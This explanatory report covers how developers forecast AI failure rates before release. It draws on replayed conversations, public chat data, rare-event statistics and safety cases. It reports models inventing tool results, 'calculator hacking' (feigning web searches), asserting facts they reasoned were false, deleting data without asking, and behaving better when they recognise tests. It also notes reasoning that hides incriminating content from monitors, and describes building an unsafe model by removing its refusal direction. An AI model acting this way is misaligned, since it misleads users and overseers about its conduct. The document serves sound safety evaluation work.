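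The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation. In real use, the new model would have written the earlier replies too, and the user might have responded differently. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for failures such as recommending an unsafe dose, but less so for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the AI.

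### The GPT-5 forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of failure, 11 were forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

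OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and actual failure rates, across 60 pairs of failure type and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation overstates the forecasts' skill, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 using the forecasts and about 0.87 using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

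Predicting which failures will become more common is a harder test of the method. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. For forbidden content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the prompts predicted no change. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with the simulation right for 20 of 27 and the prompts for 16.

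The simulation forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). It came closer to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much.

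The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
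| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. A developer that trusted the forecast would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They looked at the outcomes a day later. They then found two mistakes in the figures they compared the forecasts against, and correcting these made simulation look worse. In the final analysis, the simulation forecasts beat estimates from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed result. The March forecasts, the only ones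 made before release, had no statistically significant advantage (p = 0.13).

A forecast can also match the failure rate measured after release when both are too high. The same graders produce both figures, so a grader that wrongly flags harmless replies equally often before and after release can inflate both.

An automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found calculator hacking, a form of misalignment new to that model, before release. The audit has been tested only on this one fairly common behaviour, because no other significant new form of misalignment turned up in the ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

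### Unrealistic conditions or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. That gave them three rates:

- A: GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations (the original forecast)
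- B: GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.4's conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

B and C involve the same model and the same traffic, so a gap between them comes from the simulated conditions, apart from sampling error. A and B involve the same model and conditions, so a gap between them comes from the change in traffic. The total error is the product of the two:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the new version of the assistant gives unsafe doses in 6 of every 100,000 replies, but in simulation the rate is 4.5 on old traffic and 3 on new traffic. The simulated conditions halve the rate and the old traffic raises it by half, so the forecast of 4.5 is only 25% too low.

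For GPT-5.4, the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the successive GPT-5 models had similar abilities, and the error from changed traffic could be much larger for a version with new ones. If a new version could manage a patient's prescriptions, for example, people would start conversations that don't exist in the old records.

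### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Failure rates also change from week to week during a single deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the typical change within a deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, but the largest changes came with new models.

Users' habits are only one possible cause, because OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. The result still affects how a developer should make and judge forecasts. If the app's failure rate can drift from 1.5 to 2.5 per 10,000 conversations under one model, a forecast of 2 for the next model could look poor or perfect depending on which week the developer checks it.

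It also suggests replaying the most recent conversations available. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the period in which Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4. They had chosen a long window to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes, but later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

### Forecasts in later releases

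OpenAI has since used the method in real releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts on the day of release, including one of harassment in about 0.056% of replies. OpenAI warned that some estimates were significantly biased, and that actual rates should be lower because the forecasts left out safeguards other than the model's own training.

By the time of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that the GPT-5.5 forecasts could no longer be fairly compared with later measurements. This undermines the method, because checking forecasts against later measurements is what makes it more trustworthy than an ordinary test. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the old software and graders until it has completed the check.

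For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI compared a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one, instead of comparing a simulation with real use. If the simulated conditions halve a failure rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted 40% more forbidden sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI treated a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 types of failure whose rates hadn't changed, that rule could produce about two false alarms.

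OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 to see how realistic the simulation had become. For forbidden content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be explained by chance.

### Coding agents and customers' products

All the ChatGPT results come from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If the developer in the example ran the same study, it would cover only part of the app's 50 million conversations and none of the 50 million elsewhere.

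Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the responses that tools would have given, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

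- the record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in real use.

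OpenAI has checked one later forecast of this kind against actual use. Its simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of how staff used the model showed an increase of similar size.

The forecast for the next model was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received 34 flags for such actions on 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it may overstate the improvement because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's.

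OpenAI describes these results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company. That caution is justified, because a software engineer at an AI company gives an agent different tasks and permissions than a hospital or a shop would, and probably notices its mistakes sooner. The experiment shows that a developer can build realistic simulations for agents when it has the code, the tool records and the full session, but a developer seldom has all of these for a customer's product.

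If its contracts allow, the developer could replay conversations from customers whose records it retains, using each customer's instructions. It would have to simulate the customer's tools and would still miss any filter the customer applies afterwards. Customers that keep their own records could run the replay themselves on an early copy of the new model and report the number of failures.

Some deployers already simulate their own products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before release, using invented tool responses in the same format as real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and Nubank has found faulty tool calls and a badly configured server this way. Batches this small can reveal common faults but would usually miss one as rare as an unsafe dose. Most of the engineering work went into connecting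 the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping it up to date. Nubank uses simulation to choose between designs and live evaluation to make deployment decisions.

### Public conversations as a substitute

For deployments with no private records to replay, an assessor could use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

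Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore a rough guide to which failures are common, and a fairly weak one for choosing between two versions.

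*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The old conversations could still reveal a new problem, since they provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did.

Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six failures connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the other failures. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because the reported average error across all kinds of misalignment is only 3.6. Poor forecasts for these six failures are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

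Outside assessors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error of the misalignment forecasts rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Neither ranking is evidence of failure rates in other companies' products, because nobody compared WildChat forecasts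 with those companies' real traffic.

For the example's 5 million conversations on downloaded copies, WildChat would be most useful for comparing models. The developer could replay WildChat's public conversations on both its original model and a popular altered copy, then use the paired comparison described earlier for hosts to see whether the alteration made the model less safe for ordinary chat. As with the hosts, this would not measure the failure rate among the copy's users.

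### Whether the model recognises a simulation

All these forecasts could be too optimistic if models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected alignment test results. Replayed conversations should give fewer clues than invented ones, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked it to label records as real use or tests, and used monitors to search its reasoning for signs that it knew it was being tested.

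| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| It reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |

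The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork. For chat, then, simulation seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test.

The evidence for newer models working as agents is less reassuring. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check would miss cases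 where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

OpenAI puts more weight on its comparison of real and simulated sessions, in which the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. However, a more capable model might notice clues that Sol missed. Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in simulated and real use, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic.

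Evaluation awareness may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and infers that later models will always know when they are being tested. The finding alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it doesn't compare real conversations with simulated ones. A developer can make that comparison after releasing each new model by having the model try to tell its real sessions from simulated ones. If the model can, the developer should put less trust in the low failure rates forecast for it.

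## Severe failures too rare to appear in a sample

Some of the worst failures may be much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, the approximate limit of deployment simulation. Suppose the developer in the example also searches a random sample of 300,000 conversations for any in which the assistant gives working instructions for a chemical weapon, and finds none.

### What a sample with no failures shows

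If the failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a random sample of n conversations contains no severe failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) With 300,000 conversations the limit is 1 in 100,000, so the sample can't rule out 1,000 sets of weapon instructions a month among 100 million conversations. This limit assumes that the 20 million conversations outside the sampling frame are no worse than the rest.

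The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true number could be zero. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these side effects look more common than they are.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before drawing strong conclusions from a count of zero. If the grader detects a fraction r of failures, the limit becomes 3 / (r × n). A grader that recognised only half of the weapon instructions would raise the limit from 1,000 a month to 2,000.

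The necessary sample grows quickly as the tolerated rate falls. The last column assumes two minutes per conversation.

| Failures tolerated a month | Rate | Failure-free conversations needed | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50 years |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5,000 years |

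Collecting the sample in the last row would require every user's conversations for three months. A single failure in the sample would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 / n, so the developer would need nearly 60% more conversations to support the same claim.

Engineers call this kind of test zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have tuned a system to pass such a test. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the assistant on it and then finds no failures in the same conversations, it has learned very little about other conversations and needs to test a fresh sample.

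### Cases that are not independent

Suppose all 300,000 conversations come from the second channel, 500 from each of 600 customers. If the conversations were independent, the limit for that channel's 30 million conversations would be 300 failures a month. With a within-customer correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 11,600, and the limit rises to about 7,800.

A sample without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. For example, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reported no events in 141 trials. Treating the trials as independent gave an upper limit of 2.7% on the event rate. But the trials came from only nine distinct configurations, and counting each configuration as one case gave a limit of 30%.

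The developer could reuse the correlation it measured for unsafe doses, but weapon instructions may cluster differently. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for one question and 621 for another.

Even the right correlation gives only an approximate limit on the event rate. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves this with two sets of trials that have the same average event rate (10%) and the same correlation (0.1). As the number of trials grows, the chance of seeing no events falls to zero in the first set but only to 47% in the second, where the event is sometimes impossible. The formula for independent trials, applied to the effective sample size, gives 35%, which is wrong for both sets.

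Agents can also influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that coordinated from separate sandboxes during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Because these agents coordinated, they should not count as 1,200 independent cases.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

The rule of three applies to a failure the developer has already defined. For kinds of failure the developer hasn't thought of, the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians devised for unseen species, is a useful starting point. If 5 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 5 in 10,000.

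*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that a developer can check after every test, stopping once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit doesn't allow this, because each extra check adds another chance of error. On a collection of about 5,000 coding sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is still far above 1 in a million.

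### Estimating the risk of one prompt

A developer that has the model's parameters can study rare failures without waiting for them to appear in ordinary use. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

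Making ten thousand attempts per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions, using the same principle as the weights in risk-weighted sampling.

1. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests, and find the average difference between its internal activations on the two. This difference is the "refusal direction".
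2. Partly remove that direction from the activations, which makes the model refuse less.
3. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original finish answers that the unsafe version began. Use a tenth of the requests to find the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
4. Draw k answers to each request from the unsafe version and have a grader label them.
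5. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version.

If x is an answer, p(x) its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk of the prompt is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as it is under the original model. About 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

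In the tests, 1,000 weighted answers generally gave similar results to 10,000 plain ones. For flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report that the method needed about 5% as many samples as plain repetition. These comparisons provide little evidence about the method's accuracy for risks below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 plain answers are too few to measure such risks. The comparison on harmful requests also left out every prompt for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful.

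In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method against a rival method of their own. On three categories of harmful request, the method's estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Errors of that size are tolerable for judging whether a risk is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Estimates of zero are more worrying, and they made up about 11% of the estimates on a task where the true rate was about 1 in 80,000. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found similar problems with other methods on very small models. For outputs rarer than 1 in 100,000, some often returned zero and another tended to overestimate.

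The method depends on the unsafe version readily producing every kind of harmful answer the original might give. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of harm but reused the old samples, the estimate was less than half the true rate. The method also needs a reliable grader. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

Above all, the result applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

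### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Since prompts differ so much, the developer needs to know how bad the worst of many prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test set. They call the chance that a prompt produces the failure its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For the worst prompts, they found that roughly

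−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β).

The constants C and β are estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It is a straight line on a graph of −ln(−ln Q) against ln n, and the forecast extends that line.

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 prompts and gets the results in the first two rows below. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.75. The last two rows are forecasts.

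| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

Small errors in the measurements become larger errors in the forecast. If the value in the second row had been 13 instead of 12, the measured probability would have been 2.7 times lower, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been more than six times lower.

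In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

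To save computing time, these tests mostly measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence. A smaller test accepted any answer containing a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of any harmful answer, so their estimates could replace the single-sentence shortcut.

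The total risk also includes prompts other than the worst one. If each of 100 million conversations independently had a 1 in 100 million chance of producing weapon instructions, no single prompt would look dangerous, but there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight and that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. The example's 100 million conversations would be 100,000 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test set.

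### New tools, attackers and unfamiliar contexts

Suppose the developer lets the assistant order medicines. A dangerous outcome can now be a tool call, and the model's input includes replies from pharmacies. Any prompt-level estimate made before the change was for different inputs, and the extrapolation was based on prompts without these features. The developer would have to repeat both the estimate and the extrapolation.

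The extrapolation also fails against an adaptive attacker, because Jones and colleagues drew their prompts at random, while an attacker keeps whatever nearly worked and improves it. The attacker's hundredth prompt could be far more dangerous than the worst of a million random ones. Estimating each prompt's risk solves this only if the developer finds the attacker's prompt first.

Contexts outside the test set are the hardest to account for, particularly those where people run downloaded copies of the model. Anyone with the model's parameters can build the same unsafe version that Angell and colleagues used for measurement, and use it to cause harm. Even an accurate estimate that the original model's failure rate is 1 in a billion would not apply to that copy.

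### Where one event could be catastrophic

Suppose one conversation in 10 billion led to an attack that killed 100,000 people. With the assistant in the example, this would happen about once every eight years and kill an average of 12,000 people a year. There would still be an 89% chance of no such attack in the first year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10 billion, the developer would need 30 billion conversations without such an attack, which would take 25 years.

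The average of 12,000 deaths a year describes actual years poorly, since most would have no deaths and a few would have 100,000. A developer can learn from the first thousand unsafe doses and fix the model, but it could not do that here because the first failure it counted would be the catastrophe.

A better sampling method can't remove this problem. Li and colleagues point out that if the harm from one event has no upper limit, sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm, because an event too unlikely to detect can still add any amount to it. Measuring a rate per conversation also means treating the event as an accident, when the risk may depend on whether one capable group decides to try to cause it.

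Finding even one set of working weapon instructions in a sample of 300,000 conversations would be a strong reason to restrict the assistant, but finding none would give little reason to trust it.

### What has to carry the argument

In targeted stress tests, testers look for the failure directly. They might search for prompts that produce weapon instructions, or fine-tune a copy of the model to give them. Jones and colleagues note that this can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones if the testers attack the wrong part of the system or their search gets stuck. A report that testers found nothing therefore means little unless it also describes their skills, time and access. The developer can also plant a known weakness in a copy of the model and see whether the testers find it.

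Limits on what the system can do are often better evidence, because they don't depend on how often the model fails. If every medicine order needs a pharmacist's approval and covers one patient, a bad order can harm at most one person. Such a limit also lets evaluators use failure rates to bound expected harm. If the chance of a failure is at most ε per conversation and no failure can do more than H of harm, the expected harm is at most ε × H per conversation. But the limit must hold even when the model or a user tries to get around it, and it can't contain information that has already reached someone.

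A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. The evidence can include test results. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of software that recognises stop signs, which had to miss fewer than 149 in 100,000 test images. Meeting that limit supports the case only for public streets in Germany, where the images came from.

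For chemical weapons, the developer's safety case might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use almost never produces working instructions | Samples, and risk estimates for the worst known prompts | A change in the product or its users |
| A capable group would fail even after weeks of trying | Stress tests by chemists and experienced attackers | A method of attack that the testers didn't know |
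| Filters stop instructions that the model does write | Known bad answers that testers send through every product | A route on which the filters are off |
| Downloaded copies give attackers little extra help | Tests of a copy without its safeguards | A more capable release, or better fine-tuning |

The third claim can fail, as when Anthropic's feedback platforms ran for months without the biology filters. To support the fourth claim, the developer needs evidence about the knowledge stored in the model, rather than its refusal rate, before releasing the parameters.

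## Combining the deployments into one assessment

Unsafe doses, unlike weapon instructions, are common enough to count, so the developer can combine its figures for the different channels into one rate. The calculation is the same weighted average as in a stratified sample,

overall rate = Σ W × r,

where W is a channel's share of use and r is its failure rate. For the two measured channels this is (50/80) × 2 + (30/80) × 5, or about 3.1 failures per 10,000 conversations, the same as 25,000 failures in 80 million. A plain average of the two rates would give 3.5, because it treats the channels as equally large.

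The standard error of the total is √(Σ W² × SE²), where SE is each channel's standard error. Suppose SE is 0.63 per 10,000 for the app and 1.3 per 10,000 for the customers, the latter based on 50 conversations from each of 2,000 customers. The combined standard error is then 0.63 per 10,000, and the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 4.4 per 10,000.

A weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest rates it combines, so the developer can easily check its arithmetic. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, applied this check to Tesla. The company had published two crash rates for driving without Autopilot, its driver-assistance system: one with other safety features active and one without. It later replaced them with a single rate, which was higher than both old rates in 8 of 11 quarters. In the third quarter of 2019, the old rates were 37.0 and 54.9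 crashes per 100 million miles, and the new one was 64.1. No weighting of the old rates can produce 64.1, so the underlying crashes or miles must have changed too. Tesla had acknowledged some corrections, including the removal of duplicates.

### Bounds for the unmeasured 20 million

The measured channels contribute 2.5 failures per 10,000 to the rate for all 100 million conversations. If u is the unknown rate in the other 20 million, the overall rate is

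2.5 + 0.2 × u.

Without any assumptions, u could be anything from zero to 10,000 per 10,000, so the overall rate lies between 2.5 per 10,000 and about 20%. Economists call this approach partial identification. They work out the range of answers that fits the data, then see how far each added assumption narrows it. Charles Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that with no assumptions the range is exactly as wide as the share of missing data, here 20%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that a larger sample won't narrow the range, but data with fewer gaps will.

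Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The developer can show this trade-off directly:

| Assumption about the unmeasured conversations | Overall failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 to about 2,000 (20%) |
| At most 5% of them concern doses | 2.5 to 102.5 |
| Also, at most 10% of those get an unsafe answer | 2.5 to 12.5 |
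| They fail no more often than the second channel | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| They fail exactly as often as the measured ones | 3.1 |

Many researchers find such ranges unhelpful. Manski recounts that in 1954 the statistician Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys, but later thought its ranges too wide to be useful. An upper limit of 20% is useless for deciding whether to withdraw the assistant, but it shows that any tighter limit depends on an assumption, which readers can then examine.

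### Where a cap could come from

The third row of the table caps the unmeasured rate at 5% × 10%, or 50 per 10,000, which is ten times the second channel's rate. The 5% limits the share of conversations that are about doses, since the assistant can give an unsafe dose only in those. That share is 1% in the app, and the developer may know enough about its customers' products to defend 5% elsewhere. The 10% limits the share of dose conversations with an unsafe answer, and outside tests can support it. The host tested earlier gave unsafe answers to 4% of dose questions, so 10% leaves room for worse hosts, though it may be too low for copies whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

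A fixed cap of 50 per 10,000 is better than a cap of "ten times the second channel", because the second channel's rate is an estimate and multiplying it by ten also multiplies its error. Given the standard errors above, the upper limit of 12.5 would be uncertain by about 1 per 10,000 with the fixed cap and by about 6 per 10,000 with the multiple.

If the developer has two ranges for the same rate, it can keep only the overlap. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose incomplete records put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. Similarly, if customers' own counts put the unmeasured rate between 4 and 80 per 10,000, the cap of 50 narrows that to between 4 and 50. The lower limit on the overall rate then rises from 2.5 to 3.3 per 10,000. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one of the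 assumptions behind them is wrong.

Measuring one of the missing channels usually helps more than arguing about the cap. Suppose the customers that keep their own records let software count failures in their 15 million conversations, and it finds a rate of 5 per 10,000. The failure rate would then be unknown only for the 5 million conversations on downloaded copies. With the same cap on those, the overall range would narrow to between 3.3 and 5.8 per 10,000, before allowing for sampling error.

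The estimate of 5 million conversations on downloaded copies is also uncertain. With the earlier range of 500,000 to 50 million, and a cap of 50 per 10,000 on the rate for all unmeasured use, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 24 per 10,000.

### Assuming the rest is the same

The last row of the table shows what is probably the most common error in assessments like this one. It is easy to make because nobody has to write the assumption down. Someone divides 25,000 failures by 80 million conversations, and a later summary calls the result "the assistant's failure rate".

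Statisticians call the underlying assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether a record is missing has nothing to do with what it contains. Manski considers this rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially doubtful here, since many customers keep their own records because they handle sensitive matters such as health. In the earlier case where the unmeasured conversations failed at 10 per 10,000, an estimate based on this assumption would miss 13,750 of the 45,000 failures a month.

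Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make the same point about self-driving cars. They argue that the conditions in which a system was measured are part of any claim about its safety, and that extending the claim to other conditions takes more evidence. Even a study that divides crashes by miles driven supports conclusions only about similar roads and operating conditions.

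### When every channel improves and the total gets worse

Suppose that over a year many users move from the app to customers' products, and both channels become a tenth safer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| App | 50 million conversations, 2.0 per 10,000 | 30 million, 1.8 per 10,000 |
| Customers with retained records | 30 million, 5.0 per 10,000 | 50 million, 4.5 per 10,000 |
| Combined rate | 3.1 | 3.5 |
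| Combined rate with the old mix | 3.1 | 2.8 |

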